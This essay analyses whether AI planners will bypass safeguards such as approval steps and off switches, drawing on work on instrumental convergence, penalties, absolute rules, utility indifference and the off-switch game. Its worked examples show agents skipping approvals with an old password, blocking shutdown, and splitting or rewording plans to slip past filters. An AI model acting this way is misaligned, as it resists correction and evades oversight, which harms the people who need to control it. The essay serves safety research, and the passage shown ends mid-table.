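The easy agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the hard agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict what an unknown agent will do.

Getting around a safeguard often involves this kind of trade-off, because it opens up options if it works and closes others if people respond by restricting the agent. Tarsney's result about survival then no longer settles the matter. He thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about nearly anything helps with almost any goal. It may predict rather little if future agents live among many others of similar strength, as people do. The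 sales-report agent has no prospect of absolute power but may still use the password, because the report matters more to it than the risk.

### Useful means and pursued means

Bostrom's definition infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. Gallow objects that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Whether a means is worth pursuing depends on the time and resources it takes, its risks and the alternatives. The approval-step calculation already includes these.

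Another objection, from Thorstad, is that people tend to confuse three claims: that some means would help with most goals, that most agents will pursue those means, and that agents will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The case for catastrophe needs the third claim, and he argues that the usual arguments don't establish it. As an example, he writes that money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

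The obstacle claim can survive most of this criticism because it doesn't predict catastrophe. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown when they needed one about disempowering humanity, but avoiding shutdown is the right thing to study when asking whether a planner will get around its safeguards. His bank robbery example is more of a challenge. In it, an agent sees a profitable way around a rule but doesn't take it because of its other values. A planner whose score gave such values enough weight would not treat its safeguards as ordinary obstacles.

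In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to help, or promote, a goal. He doubts that the available accounts support the argument's conclusions about danger. The obstacle claim avoids this difficulty because, for planners as defined here, an action promotes a goal if it raises the expected score.

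### Changing the goal

Gallow considers keeping one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He adds that an agent inclined to preserve its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change them. In a passage reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to resist having that goal changed. An agent that wants as many titanium cubes as possible will want to keep wanting them, because there will be fewer cubes if it stops.

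Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it doesn't violate that requirement. When a critic asked whether the argument relied on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, Southan replied that it did not. An agent that believed some outcome was wrong might have a reason not to acquire a goal that would make it cause that outcome, but defenders of instrumental convergence can't appeal to this reason, because their thesis doesn't assume moral realism.

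Whatever rationality requires, an outcome-directed planner scores possible futures by the goal it has when it chooses. A future in which it stops making cubes scores low by its current goal, so it will avoid the change if doing so takes little effort. A commenter on the paper similarly argues that developers will plausibly build AI systems that judge future states by their present values, partly because people roughly do the same. The timing problem also doesn't apply to ordinary shutdown, because a planner that is switched off halfway through a report has lost the chance to achieve its goal without the goal having changed.

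### Exempted goals among random goals

A planner that accepts shutdown because of an exemption is consistent with instrumental convergence. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals, which leaves room for exceptions, and it concerns agents whose goals don't themselves rule out the means in question. Tarsney allows that an agent might be so averse to seeking power that no benefit could outweigh the aversion, so no means is certain to attract every agent. He suspects that this changes little if we know nothing about the agent, since it is then as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it.

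But developers don't pick goals at random. Almost no random string of letters is a grammatical sentence, yet language models nearly always produce grammatical sentences because training selects for them. Exempted goals could likewise be rare among all possible goals but common among trained systems. In an earlier version of his paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, and that anyone who thinks good choices are too difficult has to argue for it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

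Thorstad thinks training favours good behaviour more than the pessimists allow. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that it could recognize a terrible plan when someone described one. But a chat answer is weak evidence of what an agent does during a long task, when the workaround is to use a forgotten password and nobody has asked about ethics.

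Selection can also make exemptions for safeguards less likely. If Soares is right that training on long projects rewards the habit of overcoming whatever gets in the way, trained systems might respect safeguards less often than systems with random goals would. Counting goals can't settle which effect is stronger, because that depends on what developers include in the score and how training on that score shapes the system.

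## Can a penalty or a prohibition exempt safeguards?

The simplest way for developers to make a planner treat a safeguard differently from other obstacles is to subtract points for bypassing it. In the approval example, the agent gains 28.5 points by using the old password instead of waiting for the manager. If skipping an approval lowers its score by 40, the password is worth 43.5, against 55 for waiting, and the agent waits. The penalty applies whether or not anyone notices. If nobody were watching, the password would be worth 93 before the penalty and 53 after it, and the agent would still wait.

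### What a penalty has to outweigh

The penalty works only while it is larger than the gain. Suppose the task is worth R points instead of 100 and nothing else changes. The agent then gains

(0.855R − 2) − 0.55R = 0.305R − 2

For a task worth 1,000 points, the gain is 303, so a penalty of 40 is far too small to deter the agent. That penalty stops working once the task is worth more than about 138 points. If the manager has already refused, waiting is worth nothing, so the agent gains the full 0.855R − 2, and the penalty stops working once the task is worth more than about 49 points.

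| Task value | Gain while the manager may still approve | Gain after a refusal | Does a penalty of 40 work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.2 | 32.2 | In both cases |
| 100 | 28.5 | 83.5 | Only before a refusal |
| 1,000 | 303 | 853 | In neither case |

A penalty that seems sufficient when developers test it on small tasks can therefore fail on an important one, and it fails soonest when a person has refused permission.

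Developers could make the penalty grow with the task. If the agent lost as many points for skipping the approval as the task was worth, it would never gain from the detour in this example, even after a refusal. But developers would have to know how much the agent thinks the task is worth, and an agent told to raise a company's revenue may find a plan worth far more than they expected when they set the penalty. Developers could also limit how much the agent can care about large gains. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes making AI systems risk-averse about resources, so that a misaligned system would rather cooperate than rebel, and recommends constant absolute risk aversion. A standard formula is U(x) = 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the amount of resources and a sets the strength of the aversion. U never rises above 1, so a penalty of 1 would outweigh any amount of resources.

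The penalty also applies only when the system recognises a detour. If it recognises only half of them, the expected penalty falls from 40 to 20. This is less than 28.5, so the agent uses the password even when the task is worth only 100. A penalty of 40 deters the agent here only if the recognition rate is above 71%.

Whether a larger penalty would help depends on the kind of mistake the system makes. If each use of the password has an even chance of triggering the penalty, doubling it to 80 brings the expected penalty back to 40. But the system may miss certain kinds of detour every time, for example by counting the use of an old password but not a request sent through a colleague's account. A planner that can predict its own score will then take the unpenalized route. If the agent has found five equally good detours of different kinds, and the system has an independent 50% chance of missing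 each kind, the chance that it misses at least one is 31/32, or about 97%. Better planners find more detours, so a recognition rate that was adequate for a weak planner may be too low for a strong one.

A huge penalty can instead make harmless plans not worth pursuing. If the task is worth 100 points and the penalty is 10,000, a harmless plan with a 1% chance of counting as a detour has an expected penalty of 100 points, which cancels the task's full value.

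### Removing plans before scoring them

A prohibition filters out every plan it identifies as getting round a safeguard, instead of lowering its score. The planner then picks the highest-scoring plan from those that remain. Whether the task is worth 100 points or a million, the agent never compares using the password with waiting.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) describes a design of this kind with two separately trained parts. A "maximizer" looks for the plans that earn the most reward, but it can act only through a "vetoer", which blocks plans with an unacceptable risk of breaking a rule. Barrington thinks absolute rules could also make a system accept shutdown. The system could still prefer that nobody press the off switch, as long as it had duties not to interfere with anyone pressing it and to shut down when they did. Designers would then not need to make the system indifferent to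 the switch, which earlier researchers found very hard to do.

Barrington also argues that for some acts an absolute rule is the better choice. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that people would really want an AI to commit some terrible act, and a 1 in 100 chance that the AI is misaligned in a way that makes it want to. If the AI does want to commit the act, the odds are about 100 to 1 that it is misaligned, so a rule that forbids the act will almost always prevent a mistake. The argument is weaker for everyday safeguards. People would hardly ever want an AI to kill millions, but a manager might well be glad that an agent stopped a data leak without waiting for her signature.

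To train a system to respect such a rule, developers would have to judge its actions by the risks it took. Barrington's example is a painkiller that cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. An ordinary learning system is rewarded when the patient recovers and punished when the patient dies. A system meant to follow an absolute rule should be punished for prescribing the drug even when it works. By the same logic, developers would punish an agent for skipping the approval even if the report was excellent and the manager would have said yes.

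A filter doesn't solve the recognition problem, and it makes each mistake worse in one respect, because a plan it wrongly lets through carries no penalty. Barrington expects the maximizer to learn which plans the vetoer rejects and to stop valuing them, but it could equally learn which bad plans the vetoer lets through. Barrington accepts that the system will have a motive to look for loopholes in its duties, so developers still have to specify the duties precisely and make sure the system has learned them.

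### Side constraints

A rule against bypassing safeguards is different from a goal of minimising how often anyone bypasses them. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's computers learns that another agent is about to skip five approvals. It could prevent this by disabling the monitoring software on the other agent's machine, which would also cut off that agent's access. If it has the goal, it will disable the software, because that means one bypass instead of five. If it has the rule, it will leave the software alone and perhaps warn someone.

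Robert Nozick drew this distinction for human rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) retells his example of a mob rampage that would violate many people's rights, but that someone could prevent by violating the rights of one innocent person. Doing so might be right under a "utilitarianism of rights", Nozick's phrase, which the University at Buffalo's *Module 19* quotes. Nozick thought it was wrong because he saw rights as "side constraints", which limit the means a person may use, and not as a total to keep as high as possible.

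The same applies when the later violations would be the agent's own. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) describes someone who refuses to lie now even though refusing will predictably lead them to tell five lies later. Carlsmith thinks AI systems should follow instructions in this way. Such a system checks whether its current action follows the instructions, so it accepts an order to shut down even though it will follow no instructions afterwards. A system that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown.

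A penalty's effect depends on which detours it counts. If the score subtracts 40 for every detour in the predicted future, the agent will take one detour to prevent two. If the score subtracts 40 only when the action the agent is now considering is a detour, the agent won't take one detour to prevent two, though it may still take one for a large enough reward.

The University of Virginia's *Nozick on Rights* (2019) raises the question of why someone who cares about a constraint should not care how often people violate it. Nozick's answer was that nobody may use one person as a tool for the benefit of others. That reason doesn't apply to a permission system, which has no dignity to respect. A more practical answer for AI is that people install safeguards partly because they don't trust the agent's predictions, and an agent that bypasses one safeguard to protect five others is relying on those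 predictions. An agent that minimises the number of bypasses might also persuade the manager to abolish the approval step, since removing the step would prevent any future bypass of it.

### Absolute rules under uncertainty

An agent often can't be sure whether a plan gets round a safeguard. For example, it may be unclear whether a colleague's "fine" in a meeting counts as approval. Jackson and Smith raised this problem for absolute moral rules in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose a rule forbids killing an innocent person but permits killing a murderer, and nobody knows for sure whether the skier is causing the avalanche on purpose.

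If a prohibition rules out every plan with any chance of a violation, it rules out nearly everything, because almost any message an agent sends has some small chance of bypassing someone who should have seen it. If it rules out only plans that are certain to violate it, the agent may carry out a plan that is 99% likely to do so. A natural compromise is a threshold, such as rejecting plans with more than a 5% chance of getting round a safeguard. A plan with a 4% chance is then allowed, but two such plans together have a 7.8% chance of getting round at least one safeguard (if the risks are independent), which would be too high for a single plan. After 20 such plans, the chance is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. A planner could exploit this by splitting a forbidden plan into steps that each stay below the threshold.

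Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend thresholds by denying that risks to separate individuals add up in this way. On their view, an agent owes each person a justification based on the risk to that person. This defense helps less with safeguards, because 20 small risks to one company's monitoring are all risks to the same thing.

Barrington instead has the agent calculate how badly each plan is expected to violate its duties and round the result. The agent picks the plan with the best rounded figure and uses expected value only to break ties. Suppose one detour counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. A 4% chance of a detour rounds to 0, so the agent may take the risk if the plan is useful. A 6% chance rounds to −0.1, so the plan loses to any plan that rounds to 0, even a much less valuable one. Serious violations face a stricter limit.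 If disabling all of a company's monitoring counts as −100, even a 0.1% chance of it gives −0.1. To stop small risks from adding up, Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risks. An agent that runs for months would then have less and less room to act, unless someone decided when to reset the count of past risks.

Any such limit on risk can also give an agent a reason to stay ignorant. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who must not kill but has no duty to save lives. Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her but save many other people. Otherwise it will only frighten her. If the rule permits a 1% risk of killing, Ronnie should pull the trigger. But if he knew which chamber was loaded, he should not, because he would know either that he would kill Amber or that he had no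 reason to scare her. Barrington thinks this is acceptable. It is awkward for safeguards, because an agent permitted to use a database with a 4% chance of being off limits has a reason not to check whether it is.

Carlsmith guesses that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea for AI systems. People may sometimes want a system to break an ordinary rule when the stakes are high enough, though he finds this much less clear for acts such as killing everyone. A system whose first priority is never to lie could become obsessed with lowering the chance that anything it does counts as a lie. Two absolute rules can also conflict, unless doing nothing always complies with both. He concludes that aversions should have finite weight, enough to outweigh the incentive to seek power but not so much that the system is too cautious to be useful. An aversion of this kind is a penalty, so developers still have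 to set its size.

### Scoring control as well as results

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) proposes a planner that gives every plan two scores. One measures how well the plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips", or whatever else the system should produce. The other measures how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The planner combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. Byrnes points out that people also care about other things besides results, and still invented rocket engines.

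The word "remain" rules out taking control away and giving it back later. Suppose an agent locks the manager out of her account on Monday, does whatever it likes for three days, and restores her access on Thursday night. On Friday she is in control, as she would be if the agent had waited for her approval all week, so a score based only on Friday's state doesn't distinguish the two plans. Byrnes makes the same point by contrasting "the humans will remain in control" with "the humans will ultimately wind up in control", which a system could achieve by disempowering people now and giving the power back much later.

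Control also requires that, when the manager approves a plan, a refusal would have stopped it. Suppose the agent had disconnected the "refuse" button and she pressed "approve." A record of her choices and their results would look the same as if both buttons had worked. One commenter on Byrnes's essay therefore argued that the score has to cover what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Otherwise, a system whose goal is for shutdowns to match presses of the off switch might manipulate whether anyone presses it.

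The planner's choice can depend heavily on how it combines the scores. Suppose waiting scores 0.55 for results and 1 for control, while using the password scores 0.835 and 0.2. With equal weights, waiting wins by 0.78 to 0.52, but if results count for 80% of the total, the password wins by 0.71 to 0.64. The weighted average is another penalty, since enough extra results can make up for a loss of control. If the planner multiplies the scores instead, waiting wins by 0.55 to 0.17. Multiplying also avoids the problem of rising stakes, because making every result ten times as valuable doesn't change which plan comes first. But if the system rated control under the password plan at 0.7, on the grounds that the manager could still shut it down, the password would win by 0.58 to 0.55.

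One commenter said that Byrnes's proposal was far too abstract and that he should write it down in mathematics, starting with a toy world. The commenter suspected that a formula such as the product of the two scores would give its highest values to plans nobody wants, and that a strong planner would find them. They also asked whether the system might take many small steps that each looked harmless but gradually left people with no power. Researchers at MIRI had worked on the problem more concretely but had not solved it. Another commenter noted that some of the earlier formal work had scored whole histories and not just end states, which Byrnes had not realised.

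Byrnes replied that he couldn't formalise a concept like "the humans remain in control", and wouldn't publish the formalisation if he could, because it might be dangerous. But human brains handle such concepts all the time, such as "going to the football game", which includes the journey, the match and what people expect to happen afterwards. He also said he had meant to rebut the claim that this line of research is doomed, and had never claimed to have a plan that would work. That is a fair defence of the essay, but it leaves developers without a way to check whether a particular control score would stop a strong planner.

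### Do capable planners have to care only about end states?

Some researchers expect that any such exemption would make a planner incoherent. Yudkowsky has argued that an agent whose choices don't fit a consistent set of preferences will waste resources by its own standards. In Byrnes's retelling of the example, a diner pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, pays another cent to swap back, and keeps swapping until he has lost a good deal of money. A capable agent would presumably notice this and stop.

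Rohin Shah replied in a 2018 essay that such arguments don't show that an agent must care only about end states. If an agent can have preferences about whole histories of the world, any behaviour can be the best way to satisfy some set of preferences. Byrnes illustrates this with the same diner. The argument assumes the diner cares which pizza he ends up with, but perhaps he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, in which case he is paying a little for entertainment. Similarly, an agent that passes up 28.5 points to wait for approval wastes nothing if it cares how it gets the report out.

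Shah's point rebuts an argument that exemptions are impossible, but it does not show that they are likely. Byrnes denies that powerful AI systems must care only about the distant future, but he thinks there are very good reasons to expect them to care about it, and he criticises people who hope to build ones that never do.

Barrington accepts that an agent like Ronnie can't be maximising expected value, but denies that this makes the agent worse off by its own standards, because those standards cover more than results. Carlsmith adds that an agent's preferences can be coherent at every moment even if they change over time. Today it might care about not lying today, and tomorrow about not lying tomorrow. Even if this inconsistency sometimes loses the agent money, the losses may be too small to matter. Carlsmith is more concerned that an agent that won't break the law will usually make less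 money than one that will, and that the better the agent is at making money, the more strongly its search will push against the rule.

### Carlsmith's argument from aversions

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligent system pursuing them would be catastrophic. Carlsmith agrees that the drives may well be strange, and grants that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals hard enough would leave a world with almost nothing people value. But he denies that safety requires perfect long-term goals. A system could be safe because it rejects what he calls rogue actions, such as resisting shutdown, preventing people from changing its values or taking over the world.

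He divides a system's motives for and against going rogue into four factors. The approval example is much smaller in scale but has a rough equivalent of each.

| Factor | What it measures | Equivalent in the approval example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How happy the system is with its best option that isn't rogue | Waiting is worth 55 |
| Inhibition | How averse it is to the actions that going rogue would take | The penalty of 40 for skipping approval |
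| Failure aversion | How much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt | Someone halts it and it gets nothing for the task |
| Ambition | How much it wants the power it could gain | The 100 points for the report |

To keep a system safe, developers can reduce its ambition or strengthen the other three until they outweigh it. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares neglect this weighing. They assume that a superintelligence could take over so easily that even a slight wish for power would lead it to try. He argues that people can also deny less capable systems many opportunities to go rogue, so those systems' aversions don't need to be as strong. He doesn't expect developers to remove ambition entirely, because customers will want systems that pursue goals over months or years.

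Carlsmith also thinks aversions can tolerate more error than long-term goals. Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI may still behave honestly whenever it matters, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty agree about nearly every real situation. Carlsmith contrasts recognising photographs of cats with creating the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier can do the first well even with a rather strange concept of a cat. Similarly, an honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, as a plan filter does, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

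Carlsmith concedes that a system may take the nearest strategy its aversions do not cover, which is known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. In the approval example, a filter that blocks only the password leaves the agent free to omit an awkward detail from its request, which is worth 78. If developers block that too, the agent may word the request so that the manager misreads it, or send it when she is too busy to read it carefully. It waits, which is worth 55, only when the filter has caught every better detour. Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic that developers could write instructions that rule out rogue behaviour, while people who worry about this problem conclude that no list of forbidden behaviours will ever be long enough. He thinks developers may find it reasonably easy to identify many of the most important forms of rogue behaviour in advance, and other AI systems could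 help them look for gaps. They might also be able to cover the whole category with one instruction, perhaps simply by telling a system to behave corrigibly.

The search for uncovered strategies also weakens the comparison with cat photographs. A planner selects plans for their results, whereas ordinary photographs aren't selected for their ability to fool a classifier. If the best-scoring plans tend to be detours, the plan it picks from those that pass the filter is more likely than a typical plan to have been misjudged. Carlsmith acknowledges that the search would put this kind of pressure on the boundaries of a category such as lying. He thinks the pressure would be weaker if the system had fewer ways to go rogue, so the exemption again depends on ordinary locks and monitoring.

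Developers also can't easily find out in advance whether an aversion is strong enough. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith observes that people can't directly test whether a system would turn down a real chance to escape their control without giving it that chance. Developers can test an approval step far more easily, by leaving an old password where the agent will find it and refusing its request for approval. But an agent that doesn't use the password on a 100-point task might still use it on a task worth 1,000.

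## Can a planner be made indifferent to whether a safeguard operates?

A penalty for getting round a safeguard leaves the planner's reason for doing so in place and is meant to outweigh it. If the planner gained nothing by getting round the safeguard, even a small penalty would deter it, however valuable the task. Several researchers have looked for designs that remove this gain. Most have worked on shutdown, which is the easiest safeguard to model because someone either presses the button or doesn't.

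### Compensating the planner for shutdown

Suppose an agent's remaining work is worth 80 points and shutdown is worth 0. If there is a 0.3 chance that someone will press the off switch, the agent expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 points. Blocking the switch costs 1 point and leaves it with 79, so it blocks the switch. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, removes this gain by adding a compensation term to the score for shutdown:

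compensation = V(work continues) − V(shutdown)

The term is 80 in this case, so the agent gets 80 points whether or not anyone presses the switch. It would still lose 1 point by blocking the switch, and would now gain nothing.

The compensation has to change with the value of the work. If it stayed at 80 while that value fell to 60, the agent would gain 20 points by getting itself shut down. If the value rose to 100, the agent would again have a reason to block the switch. The agent therefore has to recalculate the compensation for each plan, using its estimate of what the plan would achieve if nobody interfered.

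Soares, Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Fallenstein analysed indifference in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found that it falls short. They wanted systems that also tend to repair broken safety measures, as Thorstad recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). An indifferent agent won't give up 1 point to repair a broken off switch, because a working switch adds nothing to its score.

The agent also plans as if nobody could ever shut it down, a problem that Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) mention in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Suppose it must move a company's customer records to a new database. A fast method is worth 90 points if it finishes but −50 if someone stops it halfway, because that leaves the records unusable. A careful method is worth 85 if it finishes and 0 if someone stops it. If the chance of a stop is 0.9, the fast method has an expected value of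 −36 and the careful one 8.5. But the compensation brings every interrupted plan up to its uninterrupted value, so the agent compares 90 with 85 and chooses the fast method, even though it knows that someone will probably stop it.

### Turner's result on correction

Alex Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking came up earlier, showed that for a wide class of planners, no choice of scores makes an agent accept correction without seeking it. In his example, an agent's score depends only on which of three states, A, B or C, it ends in. People may correct the agent, after which it can only go to the state they have chosen. The agent can also disable the correction and go to whichever state it likes.

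If an agent scores states A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1, it accepts a correction towards A, where it was going anyway, and resists a correction towards B or C. To accept all three corrections, it would have to score the states equally, which would leave it with no goal to pursue.

The score could also depend on whether people had corrected the agent. With a bonus of 5 for correction, the corrected states are worth 8, 7 and 6. All three beat the best uncorrected state, which is worth 3, so the agent accepts any correction. But if people don't plan to correct it, it can gain up to 5 points by provoking them into doing so. Turner concludes that an agent with coherent preferences over final outcomes can't both strictly prefer to accept many different corrections and have no incentive to cause them.

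Utility indifference would give the agent no reason to resist or seek correction, because it would make each corrected state worth 3, the same as the best uncorrected one. But if the agent could reach only B and C on its own, its best uncorrected result would be worth 2, and it would again seek a corrected state worth 3. So no fixed list of scores for final states makes the agent indifferent in every situation.

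Turner examined one score that varies with the situation. It penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve various goals, compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, preventing the shutdown changes that ability enormously and incurs a large penalty. He found that this works only in a narrow range of situations and does not consider it a solution. He has since warned against treating training rewards as a system's goals, so his result applies to planners with a definite score and only indirectly to trained language models.

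Some researchers would give an agent the goal of being switched off and make useful work the way to achieve it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes one such agent as "suicidal", because it shuts down immediately if it can. Developers would have to ensure that work was its only route to shutdown. Thornley and colleagues point out that such an agent might behave badly on purpose to make people switch it off, or do serious harm while ensuring that nobody could ever switch it back on.

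### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) changed how a system learns instead of what it values. They treated the off switch as an interruption that temporarily forces the system to behave differently. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods still find the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, as long as interruptions are not too frequent.

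A delivery robot might choose between a short corridor, worth 10 points, and a longer route, worth 7. On half its trips through the corridor, staff stop the robot and send it back, so it earns nothing. A method that learns from average results values the corridor at 5, so the robot switches to the longer route and learns to avoid the staff, though nobody taught it to. Q-learning, a standard method, instead values each step by the best step that could follow it. Because continuing through the corridor earned 10 points on uninterrupted trips, the robot values the corridor at 10 and keeps using it, so staff can still stop it.

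In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues tested two systems in a small simulated grid: Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, and A2C, which uses a policy-gradient method. Thornley and colleagues report that Rainbow allowed shutdown, while A2C learned to resist it. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probability of each action according to the reward that followed. Safe interruptibility doesn't work with these methods, which developers commonly use to train language models.

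Even where it works, safe interruptibility guarantees only that training never rewards a system for avoiding shutdown. The system may still generalise from avoiding other obstacles and resist shutdown after its release. A planner with a good model of the world can avoid shutdown without ever having been rewarded for it. If it predicts that staff in the corridor will stop it, it can take the longer route on its first attempt.

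### Giving the planner a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give a robot a positive reason to keep its off switch working. The robot's objective is to satisfy a particular person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act immediately, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0.

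V(act) = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

V(defer) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better because a person who judges correctly will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The off switch is worth 4 points to this robot, so it would give up as many as 4 points to repair a broken one, whereas an agent with utility indifference would give up none.

The robot's reason to defer disappears if it treats the person as an ordinary part of the environment. Suppose it expects the action to be worth 2 and thinks she lets it proceed half the time, regardless of whether the action is good. Deferring is then worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the robot does better by acting. It has reason to guard against an off switch that is pressed at random, just as it would guard against lightning. To have a reason to defer, the robot has to treat her pressing the switch as evidence that the action is bad.

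People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones:

V(defer) = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least 0.5, it defers only while e is below 1 − p. The person has to be less likely to make a mistake than the robot thinks it is itself. For a person who is wrong 5% of the time, the robot's choice changes as it becomes more confident:

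| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Defers |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | Defers |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | Has no reason to prefer either |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Acts |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get a similar result with a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a good estimate of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. A robot that is completely certain what a person wants defers to her only if it expects her never to make a mistake, and even then it gains nothing by deferring.

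### Fully updated deference

The robot defers because the person has information it lacks, so its reason to defer goes away as it learns. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of "fully updated deference". Once the robot has learned everything it expects to learn from people about what they want, it will act on its best estimate and have no further reason to accept their corrections.

This would be harmless if the estimate were right. But suppose the developers gave the system a list of possible human values that didn't include the real ones. As it gathers evidence, it may become 99% sure that the closest option on the list is correct. When someone then reaches for the off switch, the system will conclude that she is probably making a mistake. The off switch therefore fails when the system is confident and wrong, which is the case it is meant for.

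The system may also find a better way to learn than by deferring. If the person in the example is wrong 20% of the time, deferring is worth 4. Suppose the robot could disable the off switch, run a test that reveals whether the action is good but lowers its score by 1 point, and then act only if the action is good. That plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so the robot disables the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants.

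Developers can't solve the problem by keeping the system as uncertain as possible. A robot that knows nothing about what people want can't choose useful actions to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

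Thorstad thinks the basic idea still works where it matters most. He argues that a person's request that an agent shut down is credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 99% chance of gaining 10 points and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would lose 500. The plan has an expected value of 4.9, so the agent goes ahead. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate of the risk to 10%, the expected value falls to −41, and it stops. Thorstad compares this with his dog, which drops something disgusting when told to, even though it would prefer to eat it.

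The agent stops only if it cares about the disaster and believes the person might know something it doesn't. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects an agent to be so confused or indifferent has to argue for that expectation. Thornley and colleagues object that the off-switch design requires an agent whose goal is to do what its user wants, so developers would already have to solve the problem the off switch is supposed to protect against. I think this is a serious objection to relying on shutdown as a last resort. Thorstad's argument is more convincing for an agent with roughly decent values that has made a factual mistake.

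### No preference about when shutdown comes

Elliott Thornley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposes an agent that doesn't need good values to accept shutdown. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he first proved a theorem about why the problem is hard. The agent in the theorem can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. As Thorstad restates the theorem, an agent that satisfies six conditions and prefers what happens if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will reliably try to cause one.

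Utility indifference avoids both results by making the two outcomes exactly equal in value. Thornley instead proposes an agent that doesn't rank them against each other. The difference shows up when one outcome improves slightly. A person who is indifferent between tea and coffee will choose the tea if it comes with a biscuit. But if someone can't rank a career in law against one in music, an extra £10 from the law firm probably won't decide it.

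Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent would prefer a good hour's work to a bad one, and a good day's work to a bad one, but would have no preference between an hour's work and a day's work. Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

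It would be alarming if such an agent tossed a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. Thornley expects it not to, because real plans only change the chances of an earlier or later shutdown. Suppose blocking the off switch costs 1 point whenever shutdown comes:

| Plan | Chance of early shutdown | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.5 | 10 | 80 | 45 |
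| Block the switch | 0.1 | 9 | 79 | 72 |

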